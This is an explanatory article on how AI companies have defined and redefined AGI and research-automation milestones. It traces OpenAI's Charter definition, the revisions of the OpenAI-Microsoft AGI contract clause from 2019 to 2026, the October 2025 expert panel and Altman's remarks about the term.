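# How AI companies have redefined AGI and research-automation milestones as deadlines approach

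## What AGI and the automation milestones originally meant

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly whatever a capable human mind can do, across nearly every kind of thinking rather than in one specialty such as chess. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, names AGI in its mission statement. Its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pursues something similar, mostly under other names. The leaders of both companies have also promised nearer, narrower milestones by stated dates, including AI that writes almost all code, an AI "research intern" and a full AI researcher. Some of those dates have passed, others are close, and the companies have changed what several of the promises mean. Judging those changes requires knowing what the terms originally meant, but the original meanings were somewhat vague.

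*AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces an early definition of the term to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as a book title.

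### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

The most influential definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, a short page of principles published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described this as a wish to make machines smarter than people, a much looser definition. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, compared archived copies of the page and found the sentence unchanged since at least March 2019.

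OpenAI has also used other wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission without defining AGI.

"Highly autonomous" limits how much help a person may give the system, but OpenAI never specified that limit. Most current products fall between a chatbot that answers one question at a time, which is not autonomous, and a system that works for a week from a one-line request, which clearly is. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described an "autonomy slider," with people handing over a bit more of the low-level work each year and moving to higher-level work themselves.

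"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates AI that matches typical practitioners from AI that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that drafts contracts better than the median lawyer but worse than a good one meets only the lower standard. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) scored rival definitions of AGI on how well an outsider could apply them. Aguilera Briones gave the Charter some credit for comparing AI with human workers in an occupation, but found that it left the boundaries on occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time undefined. Cost matters because an AI that does an accountant's work slightly better at fifty times the price outperforms the accountant in quality but wouldn't replace anyone.

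"Most economically valuable work" is probably the vaguest phrase of the three. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. OpenAI also did not specify whether physical work such as bricklaying and nursing counts. If it does, AGI would require very capable robots. METR's own definition is limited to non-physical work and requires expert-level performance on the vast majority of it, including projects that last months. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats such choices as value judgements. On that view, including or excluding physical work means deciding which tasks matter, and a definition based on economic value assumes that other kinds of work are worth less. According to the news site The Decoder, Google DeepMind researchers made a related complaint in 2023, that the Charter's test may miss parts of general intelligence such as artistic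 creativity and emotional intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that OpenAI's wording does not explicitly stress generality, even though it is meant to define general intelligence.

The Charter's definition also leaves unclear whether AI must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it. The research group Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks favour clean, closed-ended tasks, while real work is messy. The result shows a lot of progress if the Charter is read as a test of ability, but very little if it is read as a test of use.

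Some forecasters are more specific than the Charter, which gives no number or base year. They ask when AI could feasibly automate more than ninety percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025. The base year matters because once machines take over a kind of work, it gets cheap and people move on to something else. Aguilera Briones, who cites this version, doubts that anyone can establish feasibility without deploying the systems.

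The Charter definition is a poor tool for deciding whether somebody has met a deadline, though it was a reasonable definition for a mission statement in 2018, when no system came close to meeting it.

### Tasks, jobs and organisations

The narrower milestones are also ambiguous. For example, "AI that does AI research" could mean an AI that automates a task, does a researcher's job or runs a research organisation. An AI automates a task when it takes a researcher's plan for an experiment, runs it, fixes the crashes and returns a chart. Doing the researcher's job also means working out what to try next, noticing that last month's exciting result was a bug, dealing with colleagues and answering for the outcome, month after month. Running a research organisation means doing all of this and choosing the research programme, including which projects to fund, which teams get the computers and whether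 to stop.

The claim that AI has automated a research task can mean several things. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a frontier AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks in six groups and rates how far AI has automated each one. At 0 on its scale, AI adds nothing. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it works end to end with little or no human involvement.

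High scores on many tasks also do not show that AI can do a whole job. If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly, the last tenth would still take as long as before. The researcher would get at most ten times as much done, and the company would still need the researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same bottleneck: as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

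Experts surveyed about AI have given very different dates for milestones that sound nearly identical. In figures that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The forecasts are 69 years apart, even though a machine that is better at every task seemingly ought to be able to do every job. Both look dated after the progress of 2026.

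Companies have set milestones at each of these scales. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which sets out when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, had a threshold at the scale of a job, that of an entry-level researcher. Business Today (2026) reported that by February 2026 Anthropic was writing about AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, "the work of large, top-tier teams of human researchers". That is close to the scale of an organisation, although accelerating the work is a much easier condition to meet than automating it.

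In 2024 OpenAI had its own five-level scale, which The Enlightened Spectator, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The top level was AI that can do the work of an organisation. AGI was not on the scale, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. More recently OpenAI has described "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people, which would mean that people still choose the research programme however good the systems become.

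### The promises on record

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his best-known forecasts at a public event in March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's research goals in a livestream, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East covered in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. ETO AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, includes the text of Anthropic's 2024 threshold in its entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*.

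| Who | When | For what date | In what words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2018 | None | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | None; safeguards follow when a model gets there | "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or dramatically speed up scaling | ETO AGORA |
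| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 March 2025 | June to September 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 March 2025 | March 2026 | AI "writing essentially all of the code" | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 March 2025 | 2027 to 2029 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" | Council on Foreign Relations |
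| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | 28 October 2025 | September 2026 | "automated AI research intern" | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | 28 October 2025 | March 2028 | "true automated AI researcher" | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |

Calling some of these "promises" is slightly unfair. Amodei made hedged forecasts. He said the world "may" reach the point where AI writes essentially all code, and he put his confidence in the Nobel-level forecast at 70 or 80 percent. OpenAI's two research milestones are goals. Anthropic's threshold is a commitment about what the company will do if a model becomes that capable, with no prediction of when.

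### Five questions about a changed definition

People often refine definitions for good reasons, so it is hard to judge a company's rewording of one of these milestones from the change alone. Five questions help to distinguish refinements made for good reasons from other changes.

1. What did the old wording require? Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody had decided. Altman said on the livestream that OpenAI aimed to have its automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Where a milestone starts out as a name and a date, the only thing to hold a later definition against is the ordinary meaning of a word like "intern".

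2. Is the new wording weaker, stronger or only more exact? One way to find out is to imagine systems that pass one version and fail the other. If some could pass the new wording while failing the old, and none the reverse, the company has weakened the promise. If it only works the other way round, the company has raised it. A wording that merely decides cases the old one left undecided is more exact, with the catch that a company choosing among several readings can choose the easiest. Some changes are a mixture. Compared with a Charter that counts physical work, METR's definition is easier because it leaves that work out, and harder because it sets an expert standard and replaces "most" with "the vast majority".

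3. When did the change come, relative to the deadline? An author who defines a milestone at the outset takes a risk. One who defines it at the end already knows what the system can do. OpenAI gave its definition of the research intern in September 2026, the month the milestone fell due, in the same post that announced its success. For contrast, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, replaced their first version with a harder one. Aguilera Briones calls that revision exemplary because it was public, numbered and forward-looking, while noting that scores on the two versions are no longer directly comparable.

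4. Who judges? Writing a definition, certifying that a system meets it and revising it later are separate powers, and one company can hold them all. In Aguilera Briones's view a definition from a party that profits from the verdict is not false for that reason, but its lack of independence makes it less fit to be a public standard.

5. What depends on the verdict? For the research intern it was mostly reputation. Elsewhere there was more at stake. Microsoft stood to lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI, under a contract clause whose history Willison traces. In the Charter, OpenAI also committed itself to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Anyone who shifts the meaning of AGI shifts that trigger too.

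### Goalposts also move outward

Most complaints about moving goalposts are about companies making a target easier, but the practice of making targets harder is older. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute-force calculation, and chess lost much of its standing as a sign of intelligence, as did speech recognition once it worked. The tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. The best-known description of it comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is anything that has not been done yet."

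At the WSJ Tech Live conference in October 2023, Altman said that ten years earlier, a lot of people would have taken a system like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for AGI. Now, he said, they thought of it as "a nice little chatbot or whatever" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*). *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reports that he also admitted at the event that creativity had come more easily to AI than people had expected.

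He was probably right about a lot of people. But GPT-4 would have failed the written definitions of AGI. It could not have replaced a human in nearly every industrial and military operation, as Gubrud's 1997 definition required. It was not highly autonomous, and it did not outperform humans at most paid work. People had changed their informal picture of AGI, which was roughly a machine one can talk to about anything, and GPT-4 had shown that such a machine could still lack a great deal. Some critics see dropping that picture as evasion, but most researchers think it reflects something they learned.

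Altman thought it "great that the goalposts keep getting moved", because this made OpenAI work harder. He also expected that people would have to agree on a definition of AGI within the next decade, if not sooner.

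## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, attached financial consequences to the definition of AGI, which a company can usually change at no cost. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so both companies had a lot of money at stake in what the term meant and who got to decide. They revised the clause in 2023 and again in 2025, and they appear to have dropped it in April 2026.

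Outsiders know some versions much better than others. The 2019 contract is public because it became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. What outsiders know about the 2023 terms comes mostly from journalists who had seen documents or spoken to unnamed sources. The companies published short lists of the 2025 and 2026 terms.

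### The 2019 contract

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says AI research turned out to need far more money than goodwill could supply. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In exchange, it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case.

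OpenAI limited the licence from the start, announcing in July 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI.

The 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's note *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This is the Charter definition with "systems" changed to "a system". The change could matter legally because the singular, read strictly, requires one system that can do most valuable work, while a collection of specialists, one for code and another for contracts, might satisfy the plural. The contract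 otherwise keeps every gap in the Charter's wording.

OpenAI's board would decide when a system met the definition. No published account mentions a right for Microsoft to reject the board's decision under the 2019 terms, although Microsoft could have challenged it in court.

Accounts differ slightly on what Microsoft would then have lost. According to Willison, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void, while according to GeekWire, Microsoft would have been cut off from future models. If GeekWire is right, Microsoft could presumably have kept selling products built on the older models. The same can be inferred from OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies."

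The clause had a serious purpose. If AGI was going to be as powerful as OpenAI's founders believed, they did not want it to end up in the hands of one profit-seeking company. Microsoft's reasons for accepting it were more practical. Some of its executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", the Wall Street Journal later reported, but Microsoft was so far behind in AI that it agreed anyway. (The Journal's account reaches a wider public through Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, an article on the news site Futurism.)

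Court records support the claim that Microsoft was behind Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between the two companies in training models. In a memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the investment, Scott described the company as "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, GeekWire reported from the trial. Microsoft needed a partner immediately, and in exchange it granted OpenAI a right that would matter only if somebody built AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, "everyone laughed at" the clause at the time.

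### The 2023 test in dollars

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment, which brought its total to about $13 billion. The companies also added a second test to the contract, called "sufficient AGI", which most of the public heard about only in December 2024. That month The Information, a technology news site, cited documents OpenAI had given to investors and reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI under the agreement only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

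Willison was incredulous at this, and it is a very odd measure of intelligence. It makes more sense considered alongside the cap on investors' returns.

Unlike ordinary shareholders, investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm could collect returns only up to a fixed cap, and the money beyond that was supposed to serve the nonprofit's mission. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it recovered its investment, and could then earn more up to its cap. In 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, remarked that OpenAI's cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining or very altruistic.

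The Decoder puts Microsoft's own cap in 2023 at $92 billion, a figure that also came up at the Musk trial. GeekWire reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of that size, about seven times the $13 billion investment, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes it as a target from Microsoft's planning documents. Microsoft's cap therefore accounts for most of the $100 billion, and the other early investors' caps presumably make up the rest.

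The $100 billion was the sum at which the early investors would have received everything they could claim, so it was probably never an estimate of what a human-level machine would earn. The reasoning seems to have been that once OpenAI had technology capable of paying the investors off, they no longer needed exclusive rights to it. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined such an arrangement ending with OpenAI building a benevolent superintelligence, paying the investors their capped return and parting ways with them.

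A footnote in the Microsoft memo also provided for the $92 billion cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to roughly double it within four years. If the test for sufficient AGI followed the cap, as The Decoder's remark that the figure "is now higher" suggests, it became harder for OpenAI to meet each year.

### Ability, evidence and the right to refuse

The system only had to be capable of earning the profits, according to The Decoder and Landymore. WIRED likewise reported that OpenAI needed evidence of that ability, not the profits themselves. When the test became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, The Decoder noted. A test of actual profits would not have been met until well into the 2030s, however capable the models became, but a forecast could in principle satisfy a test of ability much earlier.

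A forecast of $100 billion in profit depends on assumptions about prices, competitors, computing costs and how many years to count. Reports differ on who must approve those assumptions. The Decoder, drawing on The Information, reports that OpenAI's board makes the determination but Microsoft must approve the methodology. That is close to a veto, since Microsoft could object to the method if it disliked the result. Nolan (2025) writes in Fortune's *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Landymore mentions only Microsoft's option to sue.

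The accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI's board could have had sole power over the original test and shared power over the financial one. That is the most natural way to reconcile the reports, but it is a guess because neither company has released the text.

The reports also disagree about how the two tests were related. The December 2024 accounts describe the profit figure as an extra condition, so AI had to outperform humans at most valuable work and also be able to produce the returns. That would mean the companies had made the standard stricter. Accounts from mid-2025 describe sufficient AGI as a separate test that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies. That would mean OpenAI had gained a second way to loosen the contract while keeping the first. The later accounts are probably closer to the contract's text, because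 they are more detailed and distinguish the two tests by name.

It is unclear what access Microsoft would have lost after a declaration of AGI. A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not anyone called it AGI. But according to GeekWire, a declaration under the earlier terms would have cut Microsoft off from future models. One of these accounts may be wrong, or they may describe different rights.

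The financial test was more exact than the Charter definition in that it set a number, but it was a worse definition of general intelligence. A narrow system for placing advertisements could be capable of earning $100 billion and still be nowhere near AGI. A machine that could do every job might earn very little if three competitors had one too and drove the price down. The test was a sensible way to decide when investors had received enough, but calling that threshold AGI caused most of the confusion.

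### The 2025 negotiations

The clause gained practical importance when OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure. In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to unwind its capped-profit arrangement, which required Microsoft's consent. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but the 2019 partnership agreement required approval of "Major Decisions" from investors holding a majority of the contributed money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. New financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. Landymore put the amount at risk at $20 billion.

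Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the AGI clause and to grant rights to its technology beyond 2030, when the contract was due to expire. OpenAI refused to give up the clause and wanted to pay Microsoft less than the existing 20 percent of its revenue. Relations got bad enough that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint. The Decoder also reported a possible compromise, in which "artificial superintelligence" would replace AGI as the trigger. The clause would have stayed in the contract but applied later.

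The two chief executives also disagreed about AGI itself. Altman suggested that it was close. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2025 that "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and argued that the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10 percent a year. Both views suited the companies the men ran, which is a reason to treat them with caution but does not show that either man was insincere. Nadella's growth test is much harder to meet than anything in the contract, because an economy can take years to reorganise around a machine that already works.

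According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that exceeded the abilities of an advanced human programmer. A coding agent is an AI model that works through programming tasks in many steps. Landymore's article and Windows Central both relay the account, though Windows Central credits it to The Information.

On a plain reading, such an agent would not have met the 2019 definition, which required outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because programming is only one occupation. Declaring AGI on that basis would have clearly narrowed the definition from most work to some of it. A defender of the idea could reply that a sufficiently good programmer can write software to do other jobs, so superhuman coding would soon lead to superhuman performance at everything else. That may well be true, but it is an argument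 that AGI is coming, and the contract's test was whether AGI had already arrived.

OpenAI never made the declaration, and the reports describe only discussions about it. Microsoft was still worried. It could sue OpenAI, alleging bad faith, but the case might last years while OpenAI sold its newest models to other companies. The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. If the ban stayed in force after a declaration, which the reports leave unclear, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology without being free to build a substitute.

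OpenAI had reasons both for and against declaring AGI early. A declaration would have freed it from an exclusive partner that had become a competitor, and the possibility of one was useful in negotiations. But declaring AGI would have antagonised the one investor whose approval OpenAI needed for the restructuring. OpenAI might also have had to prove in court that its systems outperformed people at most economically valuable work, and its losses would have weakened its case. Microsoft had a simpler interest in delay, because nearly everything it had bought was worth more the longer AGI went undeclared.

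The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, later testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request from OpenAI. But Microsoft could still benefit from having the power to reject requests, and it got most of what it had asked for in the talks.

### The expert panel of October 2025

The new agreement took effect on 28 October 2025. Declaring AGI was still up to OpenAI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced different end dates for different rights.

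| Microsoft's right or restriction | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property | Until AGI |
| Exclusive hosting on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, of the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models | Until AGI |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI |
| Access to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
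| Rights to use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Until someone declares AGI |

Under the old terms, Microsoft's main fear was losing the models. The most important new term let it keep them until 2032 whatever the panel decided, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. The analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had given up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, a role it was already struggling to fill, in exchange for certainty about the technology.

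The revenue share still involved a lot of money. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. At the reported rate of 20 percent, Microsoft's share of that would be over $4 billion, and OpenAI was growing fast. The announcement set no end date for these payments other than the verification of AGI, so OpenAI had a strong reason to get the panel's approval soon.

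Microsoft also gained a small reason to want a declaration of AGI, because it would lift the limits on computing power in the last row of the table. Those limits were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably mattered little compared with billions of dollars a year.

The restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns and gave it a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Without a cap, there was no maximum profit for investors, so the $100 billion in the 2023 profit test no longer corresponded to anything. The companies did not say whether they had kept "sufficient AGI" in some form, and they may have dropped it without announcing it.

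### Arguments about the panel

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* made the main criticisms within days: the companies had published no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel to apply and no indication of who would sit on it. The article added that there were no public standards and concluded that the companies with the most at stake were still deciding whether AGI had been reached. It also argued that the contract, which treated AGI as either reached or not, contradicted OpenAI's March 2025 description of the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems.

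The missing procedure matters at least as much as the missing names. If OpenAI could submit a slightly better model every month after a rejection, the panel would delay a declaration but do little to prevent one. How much of a check the "independent" panel provided would also depend on who appointed the experts, whether Microsoft could present evidence against a claim, and whether a bare majority was enough.

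The argument for the panel is that it ended OpenAI's power to declare AGI alone and collect the benefits. Nolan points out that OpenAI previously had sole authority to decide, and that Microsoft feared a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. Nolan therefore counts the panel as a win for Microsoft. The two companies also had opposite financial interests in whether AGI was declared, so each had a reason to object if the other tried to fill the panel with allies.

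Whether the panel was well designed depends on its purpose. Two companies can settle a private dispute using experts whose names are not public. If the panel was also meant to tell the world that AGI had arrived, its secrecy defeated that purpose, because nobody outside could have checked the verdict. OpenAI's announcement presented the panel only as a contract term, but people would have taken an official finding that OpenAI had built AGI as much more than that.

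The panel also had no stated power to act by itself. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration, but in OpenAI's text the panel verifies a declaration that OpenAI has already made. The published terms gave nobody else a way to start the process. The change therefore protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but let OpenAI delay one for as long as it liked.

It is hard to say whether the October agreement made the standard for AGI easier or harder to meet, but it changed who decides whether the standard has been met. Persuading outsiders is harder than persuading one's own board, but how much harder depends on criteria that the companies did not disclose.

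### From "unchanged" to gone

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and its cloud division was to become the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. This seemed to conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that the announcements did not change the terms they had described in October. In a line Willison quotes, they said the contract kept the same definition of AGI and the same procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had met it.

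That presumably reassured investors in both companies, but everyone else learned very little from it, since neither the October announcement nor the February statement included the definition of AGI.

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. The announcement of 27 April 2026, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published in nearly identical words, does not mention AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share.

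It is fairly safe to infer from the published terms that the AGI clause is gone. Willison drew that conclusion with the qualifier "as far as I can tell". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the phrase about technology progress the same way, and GeekWire reported outright that the companies had removed the clause. Exclusivity has already ended and the other listed rights end on a calendar date, so a declaration of AGI would not end any of the rights in the announcement.

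*An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft* describes the result as a trade in which OpenAI escaped exclusivity and Microsoft got rid of the clause. The threat of a lawsuit from Microsoft also went away, and a day later OpenAI announced that Amazon would distribute its models. OpenAI also benefited from the new limits on its payments to Microsoft. It gave up the chance to end the payments early by reaching AGI, in return for an end date and a cap, which The Information reported as $38 billion. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, assuming that the cap counts only payments under the new deal.

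The two companies called the changes a simplification. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought they would also help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in, and he saw them as an acknowledgement that neither company was clearly leading any more. All of these explanations could be true even if nobody had changed their mind about AGI. A clause that might trigger at an unknown time, based on a disputed test, made planning hard for both companies, and by 2026 both had good reasons to prefer fixed dates.

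The trial in the Musk case opened as the companies announced the amendment. It drew public attention to the 2019 definition but produced no ruling on its meaning. Rocket Drew of The Information observed that AGI was ever-present in the courtroom but was not discussed directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

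Dropping the clause removed a bad incentive, because OpenAI no longer saves money by declaring AGI, nor Microsoft by denying it. But Microsoft used to have both a motive and the means to fight a false claim. After April 2026, OpenAI could announce AGI without any partner having a contractual reason to dispute it.

### If OpenAI had declared AGI on 3 September 2026

In September 2026, Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, was talking publicly about AGI, but without a formal declaration. If OpenAI had made one on 3 September, the consequences would have depended almost entirely on which version of its contract with Microsoft applied.

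Under the 2019 terms, if OpenAI's board had found that a system met the Charter definition of AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to whatever came next. It would probably have kept the models it already had, if "pre-AGI" meant what it appears to mean. Microsoft could have contested the finding only by suing over whether the system outperformed humans at most valuable work. A judge would have had to decide what "most" means, and Microsoft would have received no new OpenAI models during the case unless the court ordered otherwise.

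If the mid-2025 reports are right, the 2023 terms would have given OpenAI two ways to declare AGI. The board could have used the original definition, with much the same results as before, or it could have claimed sufficient AGI. For the second, OpenAI would have needed a method for showing that its systems could earn Microsoft's $92 billion, which would have grown to about $132 billion by then if annual increases of 20 percent applied at the start of 2025 and 2026. Microsoft would reportedly have had to approve the method. Success would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell through other clouds. If the December 2024 account is right instead, OpenAI would have had to pass both tests, so a declaration based only on ability at work would have failed.

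Under the October 2025 terms, which the February 2026 statement left unchanged, OpenAI's declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. Microsoft would have kept its revenue share and its access to research methods until the panel ruled. The limits on Microsoft's computing power might have ended immediately, because the announcement tied them to a declaration rather than to verification. Approval by the panel would have ended the revenue share and the exclusive rights, and it would have cut off access to research methods more than four years early. Microsoft would still have had the models and products through 2032. It would also have indirectly recovered a little of the lost revenue, because it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which would have kept the money. If the panel had said no, OpenAI's public claim would have been rejected under a procedure it had chosen itself. It is unknown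 how long any of this would have taken.

The April 2026 terms were in force on that date. Under those terms, as published, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue on 4 September as on 2 September, and Microsoft's licence would still have run through 2032.

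## Why company leaders called AGI a poor term, and what they used instead

While OpenAI and Microsoft argued over what should happen when OpenAI reached AGI, Altman was telling audiences that the term's meaning hardly mattered. Leaders of other AI companies also had doubts about the term, and several offered substitutes, such as "powerful AI" and "superintelligence". Most of the substitutes are harder to check than the Charter definition, though a few are easier.

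### What Altman said in 2025

In November 2024, Altman spoke at a symposium held by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology. He said OpenAI now tried to talk about levels of ability, because asking whether or not a system was AGI had become "too coarse as we get closer" (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*). A month later, Time reported, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less".

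In January 2025 Altman was more confident about AGI and more critical of the term. In a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January, he said AGI had become "a very sloppy term". Within a day or so he also published *Reflections*, a blog post about OpenAI's first nine years. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that it was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

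These statements are compatible, since someone can know how to build a thing and still dislike its name. But "as we have traditionally understood it" means something only if OpenAI had a settled understanding of AGI, and Altman's post doesn't include one. The Charter definition is the obvious candidate. Under that definition, Altman was claiming in one sentence of a blog post that OpenAI knew how to build machines that would beat people at most paid work. Readers with a looser idea of AGI could think he was claiming much less.

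The reaction to the interview supported his complaint. Altman mentioned that a new OpenAI model had scored 87.5 percent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, above the 85 percent pass mark. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* announced in its headline that the model had passed the "AGI threshold". François Chollet, who created the puzzles, had said in December that passing them did not amount to AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, two weeks after the interview, rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI spread so widely on X that Altman stepped in to calm people down.

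But Altman had helped cause the confusion. In the Bloomberg interview, he admitted that he had once picked a "totally random" date for AGI, 2025, and then predicted that it would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term. An opinion column carried by NDTV criticised him as inconsistent. The criticism has merit, because a forecast with a deadline needs a definition even more than a mission statement does. Without one, nobody can say whether the forecast came true.

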